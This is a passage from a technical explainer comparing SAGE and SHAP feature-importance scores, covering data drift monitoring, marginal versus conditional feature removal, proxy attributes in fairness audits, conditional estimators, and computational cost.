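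Some systematic errors also preserve the order. Suppose a regularised model multiplies every true coefficient $b$ by the same factor $k$. Each feature's SAGE value becomes $k(2-k)b^2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the feature's variance. With $k = 0.5$, each feature's SAGE value is 75% of what it would be in the correct model, and its mean absolute SHAP value is half. The SAGE order stays the same for any $k$ between 0 and 2, and reverses above 2.

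The rankings may also agree when features interact. In the model $x_1x_2 + x_3$ with uniform features, both scores rank $X_3$ first, $X_1$ and $X_2$ joint second and $X_4$ last. Under marginal removal, both scores are 0 for a feature that the model never uses. SAGE can also be 0 for a feature that the model does use, such as the one with $b = 1$ and $c = 2$.

### Corrupted and drifting features

A change in the data after training is a more likely source of disagreement than a fitted coefficient that is three times too large, which is rare in a tested model. If a feature's encoding or its relationship with the outcome changes, the model keeps using the feature as before, but its predictions get worse.

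Covert and colleagues simulated such changes in their bank-marketing experiment by shifting the months by one or recording call length in seconds or hours. The model's accuracy fell on all three faulty versions of the data. The lower accuracy showed only that something was wrong, while the changed SAGE value pointed to the faulty column.

Covert and colleagues did not report mean absolute SHAP for the faulty data, so their experiment does not show that this measure would have missed the faults. Mean absolute SHAP would probably have revealed the wrong units. If a model trained on minutes receives seconds, it treats a three-minute call as a three-hour call, so nearly every call looks extremely long. With the original data as background, most calls would get SHAP values typical of very long calls. With the faulty data as background, the values would shrink towards 0, because the model would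 hardly distinguish one call from another. The shifted months are harder to detect from the output. If calls were spread evenly over the year, independently of the other features, and December became January, neither the distribution of the features nor mean absolute SHAP would change.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, had already used loss SHAP to monitor a hospital model. The model predicted the durations of procedures, and the data covered 147,000 procedures with 2,185 features. They trained it on the first year of data, treated the next three years as its deployment, and plotted loss SHAP over time for individual features. They divided the loss among the features, rather than the reduction in loss, so a positive value means that the feature made a prediction worse, the opposite of the sign in SAGE.

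They deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the deployment. The swap wasn't visible in the model's overall error, smoothed over 1,000 procedures, but the plot for room 6 changed abruptly. They also found two problems that nobody had noticed. The feature for general anaesthesia briefly increased the error because a configuration problem in the electronic records had affected some procedures. The feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, reduced the error at first, then helped less and eventually increased it. New technology and staffing changes had altered how long one treatment for the disorder took.

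These examples show that loss SHAP can locate faults that are not visible in the overall error, but not how often it would raise false alarms, which matters to a hospital monitoring 2,185 features. Lundberg and colleagues compared their plots with the overall error, not with plots of ordinary SHAP values.

Guarino, Nascita and colleagues (2026), in *XAI2CSI*, used the sign of SAGE values to study a different failure. Their neural networks recognise activities such as walking and sitting from how a person disturbs Wi-Fi signals. Networks trained on data from all three users were 88–98% accurate, but networks tested on a user absent from their training data reached at most 65%. The researchers computed SAGE values separately for examples that both kinds of network classified correctly and for examples that only the network trained on all users got right. On the second set, nearly all frequency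 bands had negative SAGE values for the network trained without that user's data.

Part of that result follows from the selection. SAGE values sum to the loss of the average prediction minus the loss of the full prediction, so the sum is negative on examples that a network gets confidently wrong, whatever the cause of the errors. The differences between inputs are more informative. For one unseen user, the network relied too much on the signal strength at the first antenna and too little on the signal strength at the second, which was the most important input for the network trained on everyone.

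### Why averages of the output can miss a fault

Mean absolute SHAP depends only on the model and the feature distribution, so a fault that changes neither cannot affect it, however inaccurate the fault makes the predictions.

Suppose that 1% of procedures take place in room 6 and 1% in room 13. All else being equal, procedures last 30 minutes longer than average in room 6 and 30 minutes shorter in room 13, and an additive model has learned both effects. If the room is a single feature independent of the others, its mean absolute SHAP value is $0.02 \times 30 = 0.6$ minutes. Swapping the two room labels doesn't change this value, because the rooms are equally common.

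The SAGE value does change. Before the swap, knowing the room removes an error of 30 minutes for 2% of procedures, so the value is $0.02 \times 30^2 = 18$ squared minutes. After the swap, the model corrects in the wrong direction and is off by 60 minutes instead of 30, so the value becomes $0.02 \times (30^2 - 60^2) = -54$ squared minutes.

The same example shows why the overall error may give no warning. If the model's root mean squared error was 60 minutes, the swap raises its mean squared error from 3,600 to 3,672. If the errors are roughly normal, an average over 1,000 procedures typically varies by about 160 by chance, so a rise of 72 can't be distinguished from chance variation. The room's average loss SHAP also changes by 72, from 18 to −54. But only the 20 or so procedures in the two rooms contribute to that average, so if the predictions have a standard deviation of 85 minutes, it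 varies by only about 20 by chance. Dividing the loss among the features removes most of the noise from other procedures.

Drift can have the same effect. Suppose a model adds 60 minutes for patients with atrial fibrillation, which was correct during training. If new technology reduces the true effect to 30 minutes, the model is wrong by 30 minutes for these patients whether it uses the diagnosis or not, apart from the small adjustment in its average prediction. If the true effect falls below about 30 minutes, using the diagnosis makes its predictions worse. The feature's mean absolute SHAP value stays the same as long as the share of patients with the diagnosis does.

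Averaged SHAP values for the model's output are better at revealing changes in the features themselves. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* explains a model of emergency department admissions during COVID-19 with ordinary SHAP values and suggests averaging them over fixed periods to check each feature's importance. If patients with a certain symptom become more common, these averages can change immediately, before anyone knows how accurate the predictions were. But they can also change when nothing is wrong, as the average for age may do when a model correctly handles an influx of older patients.

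### What loss-based scores miss

The most obvious limitation of SAGE is that it requires known outcomes. SHAP's notebook *Explaining the Loss of a Tree Model* notes that the user has to supply labels, and that SHAP's tree explainer supports the loss only with marginal removal. Labels are not always available. A lender, for example, does not learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can compute mean absolute SHAP for all applicants but SAGE values only for those it accepted.

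SAGE rankings also depend on the loss. For the perfect model $10x_1 + x_2$ again, but with absolute error instead of squared error, predicting the average of 0.6 gives a risk of 0.594. The risk is 0.5 with the rare feature alone, 0.198 with the common feature alone, and 0 with both. The rare feature lowers the risk by 0.094 if it comes first and by 0.198 if it comes second, so its SAGE value is 0.146. The common feature's is 0.448. With the same model and data, the ranking now matches that of mean absolute SHAP.

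In classification, even the sign of a SAGE value can depend on the loss. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 0.6 when a feature is 1 and 0.4 when it is 0, and both values are equally common. An overconfident model predicts 0.9 and 0.1. Using the feature raises its accuracy from 50% to 60%. But it also raises the cross-entropy risk from 1 bit to 1.42 bits, so the SAGE value is −0.42 bits. A model that predicted 0.6 and 0.4 would have the same accuracy and a SAGE value of 0.03 bits. The negative value is correct for someone who uses the probabilities, but it would mislead someone who uses only the predicted class.

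A feature can also have a SAGE value near 0 and still strongly influence predictions. In the rent model that subtracts 100 euros per kilometre instead of 50, distance has a SAGE value of 0, yet it moves each prediction by 200 euros if half of the flats are 2 kilometres from the centre and half are 6. The same could happen with age in a credit model, so an auditor checking whether the model relies on age should measure its effect on the output rather than on the loss.

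Gains and losses can also cancel between groups. Suppose a model predicts $f(x) = x$ for everyone, where $X$ is standard normal. In half of the population the outcome is $Y = X$, and in the other half it is always 0. The SAGE value of the feature is 1 in the first group and −1 in the second, so it is 0 overall. The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.80 in both groups and overall, which shows that the feature influences predictions but not that it makes them worse in the second group. Averaging loss SHAP values within each group shows both the benefit and the harm, but only if the analyst thinks to compare those groups.

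A single loss SHAP value is harder to interpret than a group average because it partly reflects random variation in the outcome. Area's loss SHAP for the flat changed from 26,000 to −110,000 when only the rent changed, and the rent may have been low for reasons that no feature records. This variation cancels in a large signed average, but not in an average of absolute loss SHAP values, which would partly measure the noise.

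### A model with both scores

In *ImPORTance*, Carlini, Kavalionak and colleagues (2025) applied SAGE and SHAP to random forests that use records of port facilities and locations to predict which ports are most central to the world's cargo routes. For the most central 10% of ports, the maximum depth for cargo ships and the port's longitude had the highest SAGE values (0.04 each), followed by country (0.03) and harbour size (0.02).

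Some other features ranked higher with SHAP. Carlini and colleagues ranked the features by their contribution to each port's classification and averaged the ranks. Geographical features again did best. Among the others, whether the United States had a representative in the port ranked highest, with an average rank of 9.8. Facilities for contaminated ballast water and medical checks on arriving ships came next, and cargo depth was only fourth in this group, with an average rank of 13.8.

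This comparison uses average ranks instead of mean absolute SHAP values, so it discards the size of each contribution. A feature that contributes a little at almost every port can outrank one that contributes a lot at a few. The difference could therefore come from the ranks rather than from SAGE's use of outcomes, and the published figures do not separate the two explanations. The SAGE order also depended on the definition of a central port. When Carlini and colleagues counted only the top 5% of ports as central, longitude scored 0.07 and cargo depth 0.02. When they counted the top 15%, longitude scored 0.07 and cargo depth 0.08.

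## What changes when features are correlated?

When features are correlated, marginal and conditional removal generally produce different restricted models, so SAGE and SHAP each have a marginal and a conditional version. Someone choosing between SAGE and mean absolute SHAP therefore also has to choose a removal method.

### Three models that agree on all real data

Let $X_1$ be standard normal, let $X_2$ be an exact copy of it, and let $Y = X_1$. The loss is squared error. The models $x_1$, $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ and $2x_1 - x_2$ all predict $Y$ exactly, since $x_1 = x_2$ in every real case.

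Under conditional removal, a model given either feature effectively has both, because each feature determines the other. Every restricted model with at least one feature therefore predicts perfectly, and $v_f(\{1\}) = v_f(\{2\}) = v_f(\{1,2\}) = 1$. Whichever feature is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each has a SAGE value of 0.5 in all three models.

Marginal removal replaces a missing feature with values drawn independently of the remaining feature, and these values average 0. With $X_1$ alone, the model $2x_1 - x_2$ predicts $2x_1$, which is off by $x_1$, so the risk is 1 and the predictive power is 0. With $X_2$ alone, it predicts $-x_2$, which is off by $2x_1$, so the risk is 4 and the predictive power is −3. With both features, the predictive power is 1. $X_1$ therefore adds 0 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, an average of 2. $X_2$ adds −3 if it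 comes first and 1 if it comes second, an average of −1.

The SHAP values can be derived in the same way. Under conditional removal, both features have a SHAP value of $x_1/2$ in every model. Under marginal removal, each SHAP value is the feature's coefficient times the feature's value. The table gives the scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$.

| Model | SAGE, conditional | SAGE, marginal | Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | Mean absolute SHAP, marginal |
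|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.80, 0 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.40 |
| $2x_1 - x_2$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, −1 | 0.40, 0.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |

Both conditional columns are the same for all three models, but both marginal columns vary by model. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) give the general reason in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Conditional removal evaluates a model only on inputs that can occur, so two models that agree on the data must get the same explanation. Marginal removal also evaluates models on inputs that cannot occur, such as $(1, -1)$, where these three models predict 1, 0 and 3.

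Features that are correlated but not identical fall in between. Gnasso uses the function $2x_1 + x_3$ with normal features of variance 1, where $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $X_1$ and $X_3$ is independent of both. If the outcome is the function's own output, the marginal scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ are 4 and 0, and the conditional scores are 2.72 and 1.28. By itself, $X_2$ explains $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of the 4 units that $X_1$ contributes, or 2.56. It adds nothing once $X_1$ is known, so its conditional score is half of that, 1.28. In simulations with 500 rows, $X_2$ scored significantly above zero in all 60 datasets with conditional removal, but in only 5% of them with marginal removal.

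### Negative scores in a perfect model

The −1 in the table may be surprising, since the model makes no errors. Under conditional removal the best possible model never gives a feature a negative SAGE value, but under marginal removal it can. For a linear model with marginal removal, averaging the earlier formula for loss SHAP gives

$$\phi_i = b_i\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Y),$$

provided that the model's errors are uncorrelated with $X_i$. Here $b_i$ is the feature's coefficient. The score is negative whenever the coefficient and the covariance have opposite signs.

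Frye and colleagues describe a medical case of this kind, in which $X_1$ is the intensity of a treatment, another feature is the severity of the disease, and the outcome is death. Suppose half of the patients are severely ill, and 90% of them receive intensive treatment, compared with 10% of the mildly ill. The risk of death is 20% for a mildly ill patient without intensive treatment. Severe illness raises it by 40 percentage points, and intensive treatment lowers it by 10. Treated patients die more often (46% against 24%) because most of them are severely ill. But if a perfect model uses only the treatment, and severity is averaged over its marginal distribution, the model predicts a lower risk for treated patients than for untreated ones.

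With squared error, marginal SAGE therefore assigns 121% of the model's total gain to severity and −21% to treatment, while conditional SAGE assigns them 75% and 25%. The −21% does not mean that the model would predict better without the treatment variable.

The same thing happens in real data. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to classify abalone, a shellfish, as younger or older than the median age. The features include four weights and three lengths, all tightly correlated. They averaged SHAP values for the probability of the correct class, which is equivalent to SAGE with one minus that probability as the loss. One feature had a large negative score under marginal removal, but the scores under conditional removal were positive.

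### Which properties of SAGE survive?

Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional removal, but in practice their sampling algorithm and experiments use marginal removal. xplainfi's documentation calls the marginal version the standard implementation. A published "SAGE value" is therefore probably marginal, and marginal values lack some of the properties in the original definition.

| Property | Conditional | Marginal |
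|---|---|---|
| Scores sum to the model's gain over its average prediction | Yes | Yes |
| Each score is an average of loss SHAP values | Yes | Yes |
| Invertible changes of scale leave the scores alone | Yes | Yes |
| Exact copies get equal credit | Yes | No |
| Features that the model ignores get 0 | No | Yes |
| For the best possible model, scores measure information about $Y$ | Yes | No |

The SAGE values have the same sum under both removal methods because the methods differ only when some features are present and others are removed. With every feature present, both methods give $f(x)$, and with none present, both give the average prediction. In the example, every pair of SAGE values adds up to 1.

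Copies of a feature do not receive equal credit in the models $x_1$ and $2x_1 - x_2$. Even under conditional removal, two features are guaranteed equal credit only if each determines the other. Covert and colleagues state the property for any deterministic relationship, which is too broad. If $Y = X_1$ and $X_2 = X_1^2$, then $X_2$ is a function of $X_1$ but does not determine its sign, and the SAGE values for the model $x_1$ are 1 and 0.

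Under marginal removal, importance values can't be read as information about $Y$, because model-based predictive power is no longer tied to universal predictive power. In the example, $X_2$ alone carries one unit of information about $Y$, but its value under marginal removal is 0, 0.75 or −3 units, depending on how the model combines the copies.

Covert and colleagues give another reason for preferring conditional removal in principle. Suppose $g$ is any function of the features in $S$, and $f_S$ is the conditionally restricted model. With squared error, the distance between $f$ and $g$ splits into two parts:

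$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - g(X_S))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - f_S(X_S))^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f_S(X_S) - g(X_S))^2\bigr].$$

Only the last term depends on $g$, and it is 0 when $g = f_S$. Conditional removal therefore gives the closest approximation to the full model that the remaining features allow. Using any other restricted model may exaggerate how much removing a feature degrades the model, as using $-x_2$ does for the model $2x_1 - x_2$.

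### The case for marginal removal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal removal is the correct definition and not merely a convenient approximation. They separate the true properties of an object from the numbers that someone enters into the algorithm. The properties may influence one another in complicated ways, but the entered numbers cause the output, and nothing else does. To find the effect of some inputs, one sets them to chosen values and leaves the other inputs alone. In the notation of causal inference, where $do$ marks an intervention, the average output is then

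$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

which is marginal removal. Conditional removal instead describes what one would expect after observing those values. Observing that a flat is large also changes one's expectation of its distance from the centre, but typing a larger area into the rent model does not change the distance in the next field.

The main example from Janzing and colleagues is a binary version of the copied feature with the model $x_1$. The SHAP value of $X_2$, which the model does not use, is 1/4 or −1/4 under conditional removal and 0 under marginal removal. They conclude that researchers who try to "improve" SHAP with better conditional estimates move it away from the right answer.

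### The case against

Critics object that marginal removal evaluates the model on inputs that could not exist. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that treating dependent features as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, raise a related objection to permutation importance, which also combines values from different rows. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, call such methods flawed because of extrapolation errors and propose several replacements.

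The harm from extrapolation depends on the model. A linear model applies the same formula everywhere. Hooker and colleagues prove that in a least-squares regression the expected permutation score is twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variation around its mean, with no term for correlation. But the training data does not determine what a neural network predicts for feature combinations absent from that data. Frye and colleagues therefore reject the idea that marginal scores at least describe the model faithfully, since the scores may mostly reflect the model's arbitrary behaviour on inputs for which nobody intended to use it.

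They support this with an outlier detector. Each of 10,000 synthetic cases had 20 features, all of them noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1% of cases that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. The detector classified every case correctly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five highest scores to those five features. Marginal SHAP values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was almost no noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP values failed far less often at every noise level.

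The failures occurred because marginal removal creates outliers of its own. Combining readings of 0 from one case with readings of 1 from another breaks the usual pattern, so the detector flags the result. The experiment is a strong warning for models meant to detect unusual combinations. It is weaker evidence of arbitrary model behaviour, because the detector is right to call these combinations outliers.

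Other simulations cannot settle the dispute, because each side measures error against its own definition, which strongly favors its preferred method. Janzing and colleagues compare both methods with $\beta_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$, the marginal SHAP value of a linear model, while Aas and colleagues treat conditional SHAP values as the truth.

A test by Frye and colleagues is more informative because it compares both kinds of score with a standard that depends on neither. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had used LSD, based on ten yes-or-no questions about other drugs. They then trained a new forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the questions and used the Shapley rule to divide the forests' accuracy among the questions. The results agreed with the original forest's conditional scores but not with its marginal scores. This confirms that a good model's conditional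 scores measure how much the features reveal about the outcome, but not that they measure how the forest uses its inputs.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional removal depends on the goal. They favor marginal removal for understanding a particular model and conditional removal for using a model to learn about the world, and they illustrate each case with an experiment.

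For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when the ranking came from marginal removal. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal SHAP value of a feature is exactly the change in the output from setting that feature to its average. The experiment shows what marginal values mean, but not that they would help a real applicant, who may be unable to change one feature without changing others.

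The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as their sum plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to 0 and tends to keep only one of several correlated features. When they ranked the genes by mean absolute SHAP, they recovered more of the 40 with conditional removal than with marginal removal, because conditional removal can give credit to a gene the lasso dropped if it is correlated with one the lasso kept.

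With the elastic net, marginal removal recovered about as many of the 40 genes as conditional removal did with the lasso. The elastic net adds a penalty on squared coefficients, which tends to spread weight across correlated features. For $x_1$, $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ and $2x_1 - x_2$, the squared coefficients sum to 1, 0.5 and 5, so the penalty is smallest for the average of the two copies, the one model for which marginal and conditional scores agree. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas the calculations for conditional removal took six hours.

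The distinction is useful, but "the model" needs a qualification. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two thermometers in one room. If the second breaks and starts returning readings from random other days, the mean squared error rises by 0 for the model $x_1$, by 0.5 for $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ and by 2 for $2x_1 - x_2$. An engineer who worries about broken sensors needs to know how the models behave when the readings differ, and conditional scores don't reflect this. If the two features can never vary separately, because they are the same reading in Celsius and Fahrenheit, the differences between the models have no consequences.

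### A sensitive attribute with a proxy

The choice of removal method also matters for fairness audits. Suppose a lender leaves ethnicity out of its model but includes the postcode, which is correlated with it. Under marginal removal, ethnicity scores 0 because the model does not use it. Covert and colleagues describe this as a drawback of marginal SAGE, using the example of race and zip codes. Under conditional removal, ethnicity can receive credit because knowing it helps to predict the postcode and therefore the model's output.

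Chen and colleagues show that conditional SHAP can assign nonzero values to a feature that is not an input to the model. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using data on 25,535 people from the NHANES health study. When they added body mass index to the explanation, its conditional SHAP values were well away from 0, and the scores of the other features shrank.

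Marginal scores are also easy to manipulate. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then continued the training with a penalty on any change in the output when they switched the person's recorded sex. The new network had the same accuracy as the original and made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The marginal score of sex fell to 0, while the conditional scores of the two networks were similar. The new network had evidently learned to get similar results from other features.

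A positive conditional score does not prove discrimination. If a model uses income, conditional scores also credit every feature correlated with income, whether or not that use is legitimate. Chen and colleagues add that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies. An auditor can learn more by computing both marginal and conditional scores. When an attribute's marginal score is 0 and its conditional score is clearly positive, the attribute affects the output only through its association with other inputs, if at all.

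### Estimating conditional removal

Marginal removal needs only a sample of rows from which to copy the missing values. Conditional removal needs the distribution of the missing features given the others, for every coalition. With ten features, that is 1,022 distributions, excluding the empty coalition and the full set. Researchers have tried several ways to estimate them.

**Normal distributions.** If all features are jointly normal, their means and covariances determine every conditional distribution. The missing features are normal with mean

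$$\mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S),$$

where $\mu$ holds the means and the blocks of $\Sigma$ hold the covariances. In the rent example, where flats of 60 square metres are 4 kilometres out on average and flats of 80 are 6 kilometres out, the expected distance is 4 kilometres plus 0.1 for each square metre above 60. This is fast, but it is unsuitable for categories and misses dependence that is not linear. If $X_1$ is symmetric around 0 and $X_2 = X_1^2$, their covariance is 0, so the method treats them as independent.

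**Copulas.** A copula describes how features depend on each other, separately from the distribution of each one. The Gaussian copula method of Aas and colleagues uses ranks to convert every feature to a normal scale, applies the formula above, and converts the results back. It can handle skewed features but assumes that the dependence between features is Gaussian. Gnasso tested it on two features that are closely related at low values and less so at high ones. It shifted about 0.1 of credit from one to the other, while the scores of three independent features were off by less than 0.03. Vine copulas, which build the joint distribution from pairs of features, are more flexible, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Gnasso considers a straightforward fit computationally demanding beyond about 100 features.

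Aas and colleagues also propose weighting the training rows by how close they are to the case on the features in $S$, then taking the missing values from the closest rows. The analyst chooses how quickly the weights fall with distance. If the weights fall quickly, a few rows dominate and the estimate is noisy. If they hardly fall, the method turns into marginal removal. The method works well when $S$ is small but poorly when $S$ is large, because no row is close on many features at once. Aas and colleagues therefore use it for coalitions of up to three features and use a normal distribution or copula for larger ones.

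A conditional inference tree splits the rows into groups by the features in $S$ and draws the missing values from the case's group. It can handle a mix of numeric and categorical features, but it ignores differences within a group. Adversarial random forests use many trees to estimate the whole joint distribution, which is more flexible but, according to *xplainfi*, takes more computation.

A knockoff is an artificial version of a feature that has the same relationships with the other features but contains no further information about the outcome. Replacing a feature with its knockoff gives a conditional form of permutation importance. Borgonovo and colleagues include knockoffs with a Gaussian transformation among their remedies for extrapolation. Knockoffs do not carry over directly to SAGE because a knockoff may still be correlated with the value it replaces, so averaging predictions over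 knockoffs does not fully remove the feature. The *xplainfi* package accepts knockoffs only for conditional permutation importance.

**Learned surrogates.** Frye and colleagues train a second network to predict the original model's output for a complete case when some of its features are masked, which avoids estimating the distributions. By the decomposition given earlier, this surrogate's squared error is smallest when it equals the conditionally restricted model. They compared it with marginal removal and with a generative network (a variational autoencoder) that fills in the missing features. The drug data has only ten yes-or-no features, so the lowest possible error could be calculated, and it was 0.0436. The errors were 0.0441 for the surrogate, 0.0536 for the autoencoder and 0.0634 for marginal removal. The surrogate closed 97% of the gap between marginal removal and the optimum, and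 the autoencoder closed about half.

The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many evaluations. However, the analyst must train a new surrogate for every model, while one autoencoder can serve many models because it depends only on the features. On most data the best possible error is unknown, so the analyst can tell which of two estimates is better but not whether either is good.

Several software packages now support conditional removal. Gnasso describes shapr, whose 2025 version runs in R and Python, as offering a broad range of conditional estimators, and has released a copula-based package called shapCopula. xplainfi computes conditional SAGE with normal distributions, conditional inference trees or adversarial random forests (the default). SHAP's tree explainer has a mode that is not conditional, although it looks it, because it follows the paths of the trees instead of using background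 data. Frye and colleagues found that this mode's scores on the drug data roughly followed the marginal ones. According to xplainfi's documentation, the choice of sampler can change the results significantly, and there is little evidence to guide that choice. Two conditional SAGE rankings of the same model may therefore differ only because they used different samplers.

When features are nearly copies of each other, it can be better to score them together. Aas and colleagues suggest adding up the SHAP values of dependent features, and Gnasso recommends a single score for a group whose correlations exceed about 0.9. In the three-model example, the SAGE values of $X_1$ and $X_2$ sum to 1 for every model under both removal methods.

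## How are the scores computed, and at what cost?

With both marginal and conditional removal, an exact SAGE value depends on the restricted model's risk for every coalition, and 20 features form 1,048,576 coalitions. If an analyst averages each restricted prediction over 512 rows and measures the risk on 1,000 examples, the model has to run about 540 billion times. Software therefore estimates the values from a random sample of coalitions.

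### The sampling algorithm

Covert and colleagues estimate all the SAGE values together. They first compute the average prediction and choose $m$ background rows to supply the values of missing features. Their algorithm then repeats the following steps $n$ times:

1. Draw a labelled example and a random order of the features.
2. Compute the loss of the average prediction on that example.
3. Add the first feature in the order. For each background row, combine the example's value of that feature with the row's values of all the others, and run the model on the result.
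4. Average the $m$ predictions, compute the loss of this average, and credit the feature with the drop in loss.
5. Add the next feature in the same way, and continue until the model has all of them.

The estimate for each feature is its average credit over the $n$ passes.

For the 80-square-metre flat that lets for 740 euros, if area comes first, area gets 16,000 and distance gets 3,500. If distance comes first, area gets 36,000 and distance gets −16,500. The credits sum to 19,500 in both orders because each intermediate loss is added once and subtracted once. The estimates therefore always add up to the model's gain on the sampled examples.

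The random order produces the Shapley weights because $\omega_S$ is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$ in it. One pass through the order provides a coalition for every feature, and the loss after adding one feature is reused as the loss before adding the next. Drawing a separate coalition for each feature would take about twice as many restricted predictions, because each feature would need one prediction with it and one without it.

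### Counting model evaluations

The algorithm runs the model about $n \times d \times m$ times, where $n$ is the number of passes, $d$ the number of features and $m$ the number of background rows. With 10,000 passes, 20 features and 512 background rows, that is about 102 million evaluations, which take under two minutes at a million predictions a second but more than a day at a thousand. Going from 20 to 40 features only doubles the evaluations in each pass, although it multiplies the number of coalitions by about a million. Halving a standard error takes four times as many passes, because the variance of the estimates falls in proportion to $1/n$.

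Covert and colleagues used 512 background rows for their three datasets with 12 to 20 features. For images of handwritten digits they used only 128, but a single pass through the 784 pixels still takes about 100,000 evaluations.

For permutation importance, shuffling each of 20 columns 50 times in a test set of 1,000 rows takes a million evaluations, about a hundredth as many as the SAGE run. LOCO needs few evaluations but 20 extra training runs.

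Conditional removal takes extra computation because it requires sampling from conditional distributions. Luther, König and Grosse-Wentrup (2023), in *Efficient SAGE Estimation via Causal Structure Learning*, needed more than 12 hours for five runs of conditional SAGE on a logistic regression with 12 features and 1,885 rows. A learned surrogate avoids most of this computation because it returns each restricted prediction in one evaluation. In the example with 20 features, it would reduce the number of evaluations from 102 million to 200,000, though training the surrogate would take additional computation.

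### When to stop

The number of passes needed depends on how much a feature's credit varies from pass to pass. Covert and colleagues estimate this variation during the run. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$'s credits, its estimate has a standard error of about $\sigma_i/\sqrt{n}$, and the algorithm stops when

$$\max_i \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{n}} < t\,\Bigl(\max_i \hat\phi_i - \min_i \hat\phi_i\Bigr).$$

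The largest standard error must be a small fraction $t$ of the range of the scores, for example 0.01. The standard error and the range are both in units of the loss, so the same $t$ works for any loss.

Suppose the scores range from 0 to 10,000 squared euros and the credits of the noisiest feature have a standard deviation of 20,000. With $t = 0.01$, the standard error has to fall below 100, which takes 40,000 passes. *SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests a tolerance of $t = 0.025$ for a similar rule, and with that value 6,400 passes are enough.

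The rule suits an analyst who wants to separate important features from unimportant ones. It does not guarantee that a small score has the right sign or rank, since a feature with a true value of 50 could easily get a negative estimate when the standard error is 100. It also works badly when all scores are nearly equal. In the XOR game, both features have a SAGE value of 0.5 bits, so the true range is 0. The estimated range is only sampling noise, so the run would practically never end unless the analyst set a limit.

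### The cost of averaging local explanations

A SAGE value is an average of loss SHAP values, so it can also be estimated by computing accurate loss SHAP values for many examples and averaging them. Covert and colleagues compared this indirect route with their own algorithm. They ran their algorithm to convergence with a tolerance of $t = 0.01$ to get reference values, and measured how quickly shorter runs approached them. For the indirect route, they computed each local explanation with the average number of samples such explanations needed to converge at the same tolerance, then averaged a growing number of them. Both routes reached the same values, but the indirect one needed 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations.

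A short calculation shows why. Suppose a feature's loss SHAP values have variance $A$ across examples, and estimating one of them from a single random order adds an error with variance $B$. With $K$ examples and $R$ orders for each, the average has variance

$$\frac{1}{K}\Bigl(A + \frac{B}{R}\Bigr) = \frac{RA + B}{N}, \qquad N = KR,$$

where $N$ is the total number of passes. For a given $N$, the variance is smallest when $R = 1$, which is what SAGE does. If $A = B$, using 1,000 orders per example requires about 500 times as many passes for the same precision, because most of them refine local values whose errors would have cancelled in the average anyway.

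Covert and colleagues acknowledge that a looser convergence criterion for the local explanations would narrow the gap, but they add that barely converged values would be useless as local explanations. The comparison therefore favours SAGE only for someone who doesn't need the local values. The advantage of $R = 1$ also depends on having new labelled examples. With a small dataset, $K$ cannot grow, so extra orders are the only way to reduce the second term. Gnasso's 2026 estimator uses 30 orders for every row and 20 conditional draws per coalition, or about 1.5 million evaluations for 500 rows and five features.

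Rough local values make mean absolute SHAP inaccurate, because taking absolute values stops the errors from cancelling. Suppose a feature's true SHAP value is 0 for every flat, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 10 euros. As the number of flats grows, the signed average approaches 0, but the mean absolute value approaches about 8 euros. When SHAP values are estimated by sampling, mean absolute SHAP therefore needs an accurate estimate for each case, which can take far more computation than SAGE.

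### Why tree models are different

TreeSHAP, an algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues, computes exact SHAP values for decision trees and their ensembles, such as random forests and boosted trees. It uses the structure of the trees, so it doesn't need to sample coalitions.

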